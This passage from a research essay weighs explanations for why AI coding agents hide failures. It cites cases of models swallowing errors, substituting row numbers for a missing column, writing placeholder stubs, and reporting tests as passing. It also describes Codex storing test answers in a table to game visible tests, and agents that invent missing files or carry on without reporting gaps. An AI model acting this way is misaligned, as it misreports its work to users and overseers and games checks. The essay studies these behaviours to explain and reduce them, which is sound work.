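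Rarely used library calls resemble birthdays in some ways. Whether an obscure function calls its argument `retries` or `max_retries` is close to arbitrary, and a model may have seen the answer once or never. But programmers follow naming conventions, so a good guess at an argument's name is right more often than a guess at a birthday. There are also few plausible alternatives. If even one call has only four plausible wrong versions, 2/E is 0.5, and a singleton rate of 20% no longer guarantees any errors. An agent can also look up the documentation, which the theorem doesn't account for.

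More importantly, the theorem covers errors of any kind, not just hidden ones, and a wrong argument name usually causes a visible crash. The arbitrary facts that matter most here are how library functions report failure. In Python, searching a string for missing text with `index` raises an error, while `find` returns −1. These two functions are well known, but thousands of obscure ones involve the same choice. If a model wrongly guesses that a function raises an error when it actually returns −1, the model will write a handler that never runs, and the program will treat −1 as a real position. No one has covered anything up, so this is an ordinary bug by the test of removing the cover.

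Real training data also contains mistakes, which can only add to a model's errors. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of earlier work, lists outdated or incomplete library documentation and flawed open-source code among the causes of wrong output.

### How flawed code leads to more flawed code

Kery and colleagues also compared the text of pairs of `catch` blocks. Pairs from different projects were 7% similar on average, pairs from the same project 18%, and pairs from the same file 65%. A model learning to predict code can therefore do well by copying the previous handler in the file. If a user's file already contains three empty handlers, the most probable fourth handler is also empty.

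*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced Codex, reported a related effect: the model wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after correct ones. Telling it to write correct code did not remove the difference, which grew with the size of the model. Larger models were evidently better at matching the quality of the preceding code, even when it was poor. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh et al., 2023) found that a single potential bug in the code a model was given to complete could cut its pass rate by more than half. Some of that drop occurs because a correct continuation may still fail if the earlier bug remains.

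Those models were small by current standards and had little or no post-training to make them fix bad code they were given. The effect should be weaker in a model trained to repair code, but an agent working in a neglected project still reads many bad examples before it writes anything.

### Synthetic code that only has to run

Developers also train models on code that other models wrote, and filtering that code carelessly could make hidden failures more common. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 are correct, 25 stop with an error and 15 hide a failure. If a developer keeps only the programs that run to the end, 75 remain, and the share that hide a failure rises from 15% to 20%. In general, if v is the share of programs that fail visibly and h is the share that hide a failure, this filter raises the share of hidden failures from h to h/(1 − v).

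The effect is much worse on impossible tasks. If six of ten answers to the missing-column request raise a clear error and four use row numbers instead, the filter discards all six honest answers. For that request, the next model is then trained only on the four that use row numbers.

Adding tests to the filter helps only if they run the relevant code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* found that tests missed error handlers more consistently than any other part of the code. Even when agents changed both code and tests, their tests improved on existing coverage in only 35.9% of Java pull requests and 22.5% of Python ones.

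AI companies publish little about their filters, so how much this matters in practice is unknown. Filtering also makes this explanation harder to separate from the one based on training rewards, because the model is still imitating examples, but ones chosen by a developer's rule that has favoured hiding failures.

### Models can write code that raises errors

If poor training data fully explained why models hide failures, we might expect them to struggle with code that fails properly. In September 2026, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues tested this skill in *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*. They removed the statements that throw exceptions, and the conditions guarding them, from 304 Java methods in 75 projects. They then gave five models each method and the tests that expected an exception, and asked for the missing code.

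Given only the method and its tests, the models passed all the developers' tests on the first attempt between 55% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 83% (GPT-5 Mini) of the time. The researchers also built a tool, EXCODER, that supplies information such as the available variables and how to construct the right exception. With it, GPT-5 Mini's pass rate rose to 95%. These models can write code that raises an exception when a test requires it, so a lack of examples can't be the main reason that a model like GPT-5 leaves the exception out. However, the original code was public on GitHub, so the models may have seen some of it during training.

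Some failures fit the argument about rare library calls. In one, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B got the condition right but called `getErrorMessage()` instead of the project's own method, `getMessage()`. The code did not compile, so the failure was visible.

Code that passed had a less visible problem. Two human inspectors and Claude Opus 5 compared Qwen's passing answers with the originals. With EXCODER's help, 65 of 263 behaved differently. Of those, 41 were too lenient, accepting some inputs that the original rejected, and only eight were too strict. In one case, the original refused to attach a video file if an embed code was already set, even to an empty string. Qwen's version treated the empty string as unset, so a post could have both.

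Zhong and colleagues attribute the 41 against eight to the tests' failure to distinguish between several common ways of checking for an unset string, which is a simpler explanation than a learned preference for carrying on. The comparison may also be lopsided, because an answer that is too strict is likely to fail one of the ordinary tests and be excluded before anyone inspects it. The result is better evidence that tests underspecify error handling than that models prefer to suppress errors.

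### Why imitation would exceed the human rate

The main objection to the training-data explanation is that models imitating human code should hide failures at roughly the human rate. *AIRA* found suppressed exceptions in more AI-written files than human-written ones, and if that difference is real, something besides imitation must explain it. GPT-4 was also trained on public code, yet it mostly reported the missing column that GPT-5 covered up.

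AI-written code can also be better than human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or keys written directly into a program, in 0.9% of pull requests by five coding agents and 2.2% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was 3.3%, while Codex and Cursor were both at 0.5%. People may use these products for different kinds of projects, which would explain some of the difference. But the agents presumably all learned from much the same public code, so a sixfold difference suggests that later training or product design can make a bad habit much more or less common.

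Defenders of the explanation can reply that model developers select their training data, so no model learns from an average of all human code. In de Pádua and Shang's study, between 2.6% and 31% of handlers were empty, depending on the project, so an unlucky selection could produce the whole excess. But developers generally try to select good code, which should lower the rate. Defenders would need evidence that developers had favoured the wrong projects by accident, for instance by including a lot of code that calls web services, where catch-all handlers are common.

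Synthetic data is a stronger reply because it could explain why newer models hide failures more often, if they train on more of it. This remains a conjecture until someone tests it by training two models on the same synthetic code, filtered differently for each.

The third reply is that a model imitates whatever its prompt resembles. A short request with no surrounding project looks like the start of a tutorial or a forum answer, so the model should respond with tutorial code, including sample data. This explanation fits Twiss's experiment, where the whole prompt was a few lines of Python and an error message. It fits *AIRA* less well, because the agents there were changing files in real repositories with plenty of human code. If the explanation is correct, the same request should produce fewer hidden failures inside a carefully maintained project than in an empty folder, and the difference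 should already be present in the base model.

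## The case for token-by-token generation

Even a model trained only on excellent code would write its answer one token at a time and be unable to delete any of them. According to the token-by-token explanation, this process itself favours code that looks finished. A model that has begun a function will usually finish it, and if it makes a wrong guess early on, every later line has to fit that guess.

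### How the opening shapes the rest

Suppose a model answers the missing-column request by writing `def add_new_column(df):` and a comment that the function returns the table with `new_column` added. The name and the comment describe a function that succeeds, and in most files with lines like these, working code comes next. The function can still raise an error, but a plain sentence to the user would now be out of place. Starting the function body with `try:` commits the model further, because Python requires an `except` or `finally` after a `try` block.

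The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how an opening can matter.

| Opening | Continuation | Chance of the whole answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence to the user (20%) | Says the column is missing | 20% | Honest stop |
| Check for the column (30%) | Clear error (80%) | 24% | Honest stop |
| | Row numbers (20%) | 6% | Hidden failure |
| `try:` (50%) | `pass` (40%) | 20% | Hidden failure |
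| | Row numbers (30%) | 15% | Hidden failure |
| | Clear error (30%) | 15% | Honest stop |

If the product samples in proportion to these probabilities, the model stops honestly 59% of the time. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next step, it writes `try:`, then `pass`, and hides the failure every time. That complete answer has a probability of 20%, lower than the 24% for the check followed by a clear error.

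Generating code token by token is not enough to produce this bias. A chain of next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over complete programs, including one that strongly favours honest stops. The pretraining error bound from Kalai and colleagues also doesn't depend on the order of writing. The explanation needs a further cause, such as greedy decoding or a model that can't tell where its opening will lead. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue for something like the second, saying that pretraining rewards text that fits its immediate surroundings, whether or not it follows logically.

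The evidence on greedy decoding is thin. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave models a puzzle about when two trains meet. They compared the probability each model assigned to its own answer with the probability it assigned to a correct solution they had shown it. They found little sign that greedy decoding had missed a better answer, even though showing the solution should have made it more probable. This result is weak evidence about code because it comes from a single arithmetic puzzle.

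A wrong guess can also affect what the model writes next. If the model takes `index_value` to mean the row number, it may write a comment explaining that choice and a unit test that expects 1, 2, 3. The test passes because it repeats the mistake, and the model may then report in its summary that the test passes.

### The compounding-error calculation

Longer programs offer more chances for a first mistake. If each line is right with probability 99%, independently of the others, a 100-line program is right throughout with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how long a task can be before the chance of completing it without a mistake falls to s:

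number of steps ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

Here p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, a program can be at most 69 lines long at 99% accuracy and 693 lines at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy therefore makes much longer programs feasible.

Real mistakes are not independent. If they came in blocks of ten lines, a 1% average error rate would leave about 90% of 100-line programs free of mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant text, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows.

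This unevenness doesn't help much by itself. If ten lines in a hundred each carry a 10% risk and the others carry none, the chance of a correct program is 35%, slightly worse than before. It would help if the number of difficult decisions grew more slowly than the program. A 1,000-line program with the same ten decisions would still have a 35% chance of being correct, whereas the simple calculation gives 0.004%. Arbuzov and colleagues expect this slower growth, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark.

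Models can also revise what they have written. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors accumulated with length in the language models of its time. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a similar decline in reliability, but assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption doesn't hold for coding agents, which can reopen a file and rewrite it.

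Most importantly, compounding errors don't specifically predict hidden failures. Suppose each line has a 0.5% chance of a fault that crashes the program and a 0.5% chance of a silent fault, which gives no signal. At 100 lines, about 24% of programs run to the end with a silent fault. At 1,000 lines, fewer than 1% do, because almost every program crashes. If an agent then repairs all the crashes and changes nothing else, about 99% of the 1,000-line programs will run to the end with a silent fault, though most of these faults would be ordinary bugs.

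### Snowballing errors

The best-known evidence that models defend early mistakes predates reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Most of the questions take several steps to work out, but both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly.

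The models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime, saying that it equals 13 × 745. When Zhang and colleagues asked about such claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own as false and ChatGPT recognised 67%. A model that habitually answered "No" could produce the prime-number result, since it would be wrong about every prime and right to reject every false factor. That habit can't explain the senator and flight questions, where the wrong answer was "Yes". However, recognising a false claim in a new conversation doesn't show that the model had detected it while writing, which is a question about its internal workings.

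Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the questions about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately. Sampling more randomly made little difference. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission of the error and a correction.

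According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), snowballing happens because a false premise strengthens learned associations. The same could happen in code. Once a program contains a variable called `fallback_price`, a line that uses it becomes more likely.

### What reasoning models changed

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether a model's past mistakes cause new ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. They also replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes, and checked whether the models made the hundredth addition correctly from whatever total came before it.

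The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models became. Larger models stayed more accurate with a long history, but even those with more than 200 billion parameters were less accurate when it was full of errors. But with reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models stayed accurate even when every previous answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, training with rewards may make a model aim for a correct result instead of continuing the pattern in front of it. Second, reasoning models work through each turn afresh, and the ones tested rarely referred to their earlier answers. Removing the old turns helped models without reasoning too, which supports the second reason.

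Addition is much simpler than programming, and an agent's earlier mistakes remain in the project's files after the conversation ends, where the agent has to read them before it can continue. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that writing one token at a time doesn't make snowballing unavoidable, since the reasoning models also write that way.

### Programs that stop short

A program can also be incomplete without containing a mistake. Providers limit the number of tokens in a response, and code that reaches the limit usually breaks off partway through a function. The failure is visible because the code won't run, so Lee and colleagues group code that stops early with syntax errors.

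*LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures, limited responses to 7,168 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached that limit in 12.3% of its responses overall and 26.1% of those in Go, while the other models reached it less than 1% of the time. *GVS5H* (2026), which tests a way for models to coordinate their own coding work, used a limit of 128,000 tokens and recorded no cut-offs in 500 single-call runs each of GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen3.8 models still reached that limit more often, but a hard cap can't explain much missing code from models like GPT-5.6.

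Models may also learn to stop early. Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words. When they told it to be as detailed as possible and raised the temperature, it wrote 988. It was evidently able to write the full essay, although the test used only a few prompts and no code. *LIFEBench* (2025) likewise found that models refused to produce long outputs, or produced only part of them, for reasons other than inherent limits. A short answer isn't a hidden failure if the model openly declines to write more.

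Placeholders are more deceptive. In 2023, programmers complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and was replacing code with comments such as "rest of the code here". *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports a test of Aider, an open-source coding tool, on 89 Python tasks that required moving a method out of a large class. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholder comments in 12 tasks, but in only four when asked to write its changes in unified diff format, a standard way of marking added and deleted lines.

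The overall score rose from 20% to 61%, a gain of about 36 tasks, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than fewer placeholders. Emotional appeals, including a promise of a $2,000 tip, lowered the scores. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reported that the January release was lazier still, and Aider (2024) reported the same of the April version with Vision.

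The model and the tasks stayed the same while the output format changed, so length alone can't explain the placeholders. Aider's explanation is that a diff looks like data for a program to read, while the old format was more like talking to a person. People often abbreviate code when they explain a change to each other, so imitation of human habits explains this result at least as well as a problem with long outputs does.

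Translation gives a clearer measure of omission because the original shows what should be there. In *LLMigrate*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate parts of the Linux kernel from C to Rust. It left out substantial blocks in 1.67% of translations below 200 lines and 47.4% at about 700 lines. If omissions were independent slips at a constant rate per line, the rate at 700 lines would be only about 6% to 11%, assuming the short translations averaged between 100 and 200 lines. Something else must discourage the model from writing very long answers, plausibly a learned response length. Translating one function at a time greatly reduced omissions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o may have dropped code to satisfy Rust's strict compiler, which would be closer to hiding a failure.

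*Decalage* (2026) reports more recent figures from small models. More than a quarter of the functions they generated were stubs, and 18.2% had empty bodies. Some had comments beginning "in a real implementation". But only 1% to 22% of the 166 sections of code compiled, depending on the model, partly because functions used undefined data types. Most of these programs were therefore visibly broken as well as incomplete.

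### Whether length and revision matter as predicted

If token-by-token generation causes hidden failures, they should become more common as programs get longer and less common when a model can plan, run and revise its code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of the first prediction. It had agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, build 30 systems, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run tests of individual features. Held-out tests then checked whether the same features worked together.

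The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the held-out ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on systems below 10,000 lines and 100 points on systems above 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

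This fits the prediction, but the longer systems also had far fewer visible tests per line. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or about ten per thousand lines. The long ones averaged 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or just over one per thousand. An agent could therefore leave more faults in a large system without failing a visible test, even if length had no effect on how it wrote each line.

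The prediction about revision was less accurate. The agents repeatedly ran the tests and revised their work, but more rounds didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on an SQL database from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on a C compiler. Running code helps when the result reveals the fault and the agent can fix it. Nogueira and colleagues found the same limitation on a smaller scale when they returned error messages to models and some crashes became wrong output.

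The evidence on planning is mixed. Reasoning protected Qwen3 from the effects of its past mistakes, but in *Decalage*, a prompt that changed the models' written reasoning did not clearly change the number of stubs. The models in that study were small, so a capable reasoning model might do better.

### Errors that look deliberate

Token-by-token generation explains mistakes and omissions better than it explains swallowed exceptions. After `except KeyError:`, a model can write `pass` or `raise`, and either word lets it finish the program. Writing one token at a time gives the model no reason to choose `pass`, so a preference for it must come from the probabilities the model learned from its data or later training.

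Twiss's result also fits this explanation poorly. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both generate code token by token, but GPT-5 can also reason before it answers. If the explanation were right, GPT-5 should have hidden the missing column less often than GPT-4, but it did so more often. GPT-5 may not have reasoned much about such a short request, but a long chain of commitments could not have built up in code as short as `df.index + 1` either.

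The model's commitment to what it has already written is a better explanation for false reports. A summary that opens with "I've added the column and" naturally continues with "checked the values", whether or not the agent checked them. Commitment could also explain why an agent keeps building on a stub after writing code that calls the stub.

The most elaborate cases are harder to attribute to momentum. Zhao and colleagues describe one in which Codex used an existing compiler to work out the expected output of the visible tests, then stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run selected the table because it scored higher on the visible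 tests. Such deliberate exploits were rare in the study, and most failures came from features that worked separately but not together.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, found attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 tasks it audited, though none earned any reward. Several attempts took more than 30 steps, and the attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Long tasks may therefore produce more shortcuts because the shortcuts save more work. Token-by-token generation could still explain the later steps of an exploit, if each step makes the next more likely, but it would not explain the first step.

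## The case for missing context

Good training data and careful generation don't help if the model lacks a fact that the task depends on. The fact might be the definition of a function in another file, a change in the latest version of a library, the layout of a database or a password. If it is missing from both the training data and the prompt, the model has to guess, ask or stop. According to the missing-context explanation, most hidden failures are such guesses, and supplying the information would prevent them.

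### From repository to prompt

Many repositories are too large to fit in a prompt, so coding tools select parts of them. *MRCoder* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing those parts, describes a common procedure in which the tool splits the source code into functions and classes, compares each with the request, and gives the model the most similar ones. Each of these steps can lose information.

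This procedure searches only source code, so it misses a database schema stored in a data file. Passwords and access keys shouldn't be in the repository at all, so no search of it can supply them. The placeholder key in DAPLab's journal app stood in for a missing key of this kind.

Ranking by similarity causes a different problem, because the code most like the request isn't always the code the model needs. A validation function that every new record must pass through may share no words with a request to add a record. Ravuri (2026), in *RCL*, therefore proposes measuring coverage:

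coverage = (needed definitions that the search returned) / (all needed definitions)

If a correct answer depends on four definitions and the search returns three, coverage is 75%, however relevant those three are.

The tool then discards everything below a cutoff. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of searching Python library documentation. The best one, which matches words, usually put the right page in its top five for 72% to 94% of tasks. But those pages contained the code examples the researchers had used to write the tasks. Without the examples, no method found the right page more than 33% of the time.

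Some recent models accept prompts of up to a million tokens, but *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) notes that models become less accurate when the relevant information gets "lost in the middle" of a long context, particularly in tasks with many steps. DAPLab observed that agents failed more often as the number of files grew, which is consistent with this, but could also be because larger projects have more parts that must agree.

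Even the right file may not help if it is out of date. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) points out that relying on stale code can by itself cause a model to make errors. *Learning to Code with Context* (2025) lists cases in which a model retrieved the correct item and then ignored it. Sometimes only the user has the information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 112 badly underspecified issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, and found that 65% lacked information about the error itself.

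### A wrong field name

Suppose an online shop stores each order as a Python dictionary, and a user asks a model for a function that adds up refunds. The schema, in `schema/orders.json`, calls the field `refund_cents`. The search for relevant context covers only Python code, so it misses the schema and returns `total_sales` and `send_refund_email`, which share words with the request. Neither function reads the refund field, but `total_sales` uses `order["sale_amount"]`, so the model guesses that refunds are in `refund_amount`. It could use that guess in two ways.

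```python
# Version 1
def total_refunds(orders):
    return sum(order["refund_amount"] for order in orders)

# Version 2
def total_refunds(orders):
    return sum(order.get("refund_amount", 0) for order in orders)
```

Version 1 stops with `KeyError: 'refund_amount'` on the first order. Version 2 returns 0 for any list of orders, so the shop appears to have refunded nothing. The missing schema explains why both versions use the wrong key, but only the default in version 2 hides the mistake.

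There may be a good reason for that default. Most orders have no refund, so treating a missing value as zero is sensible if the field is optional. With the right name, version 2 would be correct. Missing context explains hidden failures most persuasively in cases like this, where it makes an otherwise harmless default hide a failure.

The missing-context explanation is less persuasive when the agent already has the schema. In one DAPLab example, a database held two identifiers for each ticket, `firestore_id` and `jira_id`, and the agent passed the wrong one to the function that updated a ticket's status. DAPLab adds that agents misunderstand even data models they generated themselves.

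### Invented packages

Package names are a convenient test of guessing because anyone can check whether a package exists. In the best-known study, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released by mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and checked the package names they gave against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages did not exist, so the best new model did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, the best from 2024, at 3.59%. The models had no access to a registry, and Churilov did not test agents that could look names up.

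All five models had 104 invented package names in common. These were under 5% of the distinct invented names but made up 42% of the times a model used one. Churilov suggests that tutorials and posts using informal package names may have taught every model the same mistakes. A model's training data therefore seems to determine which names it invents, though missing information may explain why it has to guess.

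Installing an invented package normally fails visibly. It becomes dangerous if someone registers the name, because the installation then succeeds and runs whatever that person uploaded. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 were registered within about six months, at least one with malware. Existing packages that imitate well-known projects may be a bigger problem. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and flagged a suspect package in 24% of runs. Half of the flagged names already belonged to low-quality imitations, so installing them would produce no error.

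### Library calls with and without documentation

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the right information helps. They gave four models a few lines of code and the expected output, and asked for the library call that would produce that output. The table shows the share of correct answers for Ibis, a data-analysis library that is relatively rare in public code.

| Model | No documentation | Top five pages from the search | Only the correct page |
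|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 23% | 67% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 63% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 22% | 54% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 5% | 45% | 62% |

The gap between the last two columns exists partly because searches missed the correct page and partly because similar pages distracted the model. In one task that called for `starts_with`, the search also returned the page for `ends_with`, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B chose the wrong function. It succeeded when given only the correct page.

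These gains are somewhat inflated because the correct page included the example the task was based on. In a harder test on 133 functions from another library, Ivy, the page contained a different example, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B still improved from 56% to 83%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite scored higher with the example removed (80%) than with it (69%), because models often copied a usage that didn't fit the task.

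Documentation can help a model, but irrelevant documentation can make it worse. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested how well models write calls to Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. For calls that were rare in public code, documentation raised GPT-4o's rate of valid calls from 39% to 48%. But when StarCoder2-3B, a small model, received the wrong page half the time, its rate of valid calls fell from 84% to 67% for common calls.

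Complete information does not remove all the errors either. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 mostly small or older models on 270 library changes made after their training. When the models were given only a short note about a change, 43% of the programs that adopted the change ran successfully. Full documentation raised this to 66%. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) found that models given the specifications of exactly the private functions a task required did not consistently do better when they were also given the functions' source code.

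### Repository context supplied or withheld

Evidence from whole repositories is less conclusive. Ravuri built a small codebase of 16 methods and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer nine requests. With an ordinary similarity search, the model called ten methods that didn't exist. Retrieving more code for every request raised average coverage from 78% to 94%, but the model still made ten such calls. A targeted second search for missing definitions reduced the total to seven.

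The second search ran on only three requests, and invented calls on those fell from seven to three. On the other six requests, the two systems gave the model identical prompts, yet invented calls rose from three to four. With so few requests and only one answer to each, the improvement could be due to chance.

*PolyCodeEval* (2026) compared generating a repository from scratch with generating it from a skeleton of files and interfaces. With the skeleton, more repositories passed all their tests but fewer built successfully, because the new code had to fit an existing structure. More context can thus produce both more complete programs and more visible failures.

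A cleaner design changes only the context. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) does this for security. It removes a section of code from a file, asks a model to rewrite it given either that file alone or the file plus other parts of the repository, and compares the results. Researchers could measure the effect of context on hidden failures in the same way by counting those failures instead of successful attacks.

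### Why the gap goes unreported

Missing context explains why code is wrong much better than it explains why the failure is hidden. In a case from *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of automated program repair, a model wrote a call to `removeGlobal`, a plausible name that did not exist in the project, and the code failed to compile. Lee and colleagues likewise classify misused libraries and undefined names as errors that appear when the program runs. A wrong guess usually causes a visible error, so hiding the failure often takes a further step, such as substituting a default value or adding a handler that discards the error.

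Missing context is a particularly poor explanation for GPT-5's response to Twiss's request because the error message had already identified the missing column. GPT-5 lacked information about why the column was missing or what the user wanted instead, but it had enough to report the problem.

Defenders of the explanation can reply that most gaps don't come with an error message. In the refund example, the model has no sign that a schema exists, and the retrieved functions look adequate. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant but doesn't contain the answer, so a model that treats relevant context as sufficient would try to answer anyway.

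### Whether models can recognise insufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on factual questions. It defines context as sufficient if the context contains enough information for a definitive answer. Adding retrieved text made models less likely to say they didn't know. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without the text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%.

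Some of that fall is desirable, since the text often contained the answer. Gemma, a smaller model, had more worrying results. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 10% of questions wrongly with no context and 66% with insufficient context. The questions with insufficient context may have been harder, but a difference this large suggests that partial information encourages guessing.

Yet models can often recognise missing context when asked. In a test of 115 cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 93% accurate at judging whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question, after seeing one worked example. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) goes further by having a model propose several pieces of information that might be missing and then check the proposals against the passage. If these abilities carry over to code, some gaps go unreported because the model never checks for them, even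 though it could.

Stopping at every gap in the context would also be a mistake. The models in Joren and colleagues' study answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient, often because they had already learned the answer or could infer it. When writing code, a model can similarly make a guess and label it, for example with a comment marking `refund_amount` as an assumed name.

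Code may be harder to judge than a passage of text because the missing piece could be anywhere in the repository. Ravuri argues that a model cannot give reliable confidence estimates about private functions it has never seen. But an agent that can open files can look for any schema it needs before it writes a function. If it doesn't look, it fails because it didn't investigate, even though the information was available.

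### Agents with the facts removed

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers deleted every fact a coding task required, so no agent could find the right answer. They counted a trial as "reported" if the agent said in its final message that it was blocked or asked for the missing value, and as "fabricated" if the agent created the missing file. All other trials counted as "carried on".

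| Model | Tool | Reported | Carried on | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Claude Code | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable | Claude Code | 6 of 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude Code | 2 of 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 1 of 8 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | Codex CLI | 0 of 8 | 8 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | opencode | 0 of 6 | 6 | 0 |

All the agents lacked the same information, but their responses ranged from always reporting the gap to never reporting it. The four Claude models ran in the same tool, so the differences between them can't come from the tool. If Opus and Haiku reported gaps at the same underlying rate, a split as uneven as eight against one would occur about once in 700 comparisons. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 each ran in a different tool, which could account for part of their results.

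An agent that carried on did not necessarily hide a failure, since its code might still raise a clear error. The researchers also identified reports by searching for explicit statements, so they may have missed some with unusual wording. Even so, missing context alone can't explain why Opus reported the problem every time and Haiku only once.

A further 96 trials make it less likely that Haiku was simply worse at noticing the gap, the explanation the defenders' reply would suggest. In half of them, the placeholder for the missing value included a note that it had been withheld for a trial. Haiku reported being blocked in 8 of 48 trials under one condition and 5 of 48 under the other, a difference well within chance. Unless it overlooked the placeholder, Haiku usually carried on even after reading that the value was missing.

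## The case for benchmark scoring

Claude Haiku lost nothing by carrying on after it read that a value was missing, at least under the scoring rules of most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. An agent that stops and reports a problem scores zero. An agent that submits a program anyway also scores zero if the program is wrong, but the program might pass. According to the benchmark-scoring explanation, developers build and select models to do well on such tests, and so end up with models that always submit something.

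### Why guessing beats stopping

Kalai and colleagues make this argument in the same paper as their pretraining error bound. They call a grader binary if it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or any form of "I don't know". Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Answering then scores p on average and declining scores 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero, even if it is one in a thousand.

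Their proof covers any beliefs the model might have about the right answer, as long as some answer can score 1. If no program can pass the tests, that condition fails. An attempt and an honest stop then both score zero, so the scoring gives the model no reason to prefer either. But in the missing-column example, row numbers can pass a weak test, so an attempt can score higher than an honest stop.

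Always submitting a program can raise a model's score enough to change its ranking. Suppose two models can each solve 60 of 100 tasks and have a 10% chance of solving each of the other 40. One stops without submitting a program on those 40 and scores 60. The other always submits one, so on average it scores 64 and delivers 36 broken programs.

Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove this incentive. Kalai and colleagues note that the result holds for any language model, so guessing still improves the expected score whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. They also doubt that a few extra benchmarks for honesty would help. If a model starts too many answers with "Certainly", one dedicated test can fix the habit, because dropping the word barely affects scores on other tests. But stopping when unsure lowers the score on every pass/fail benchmark.

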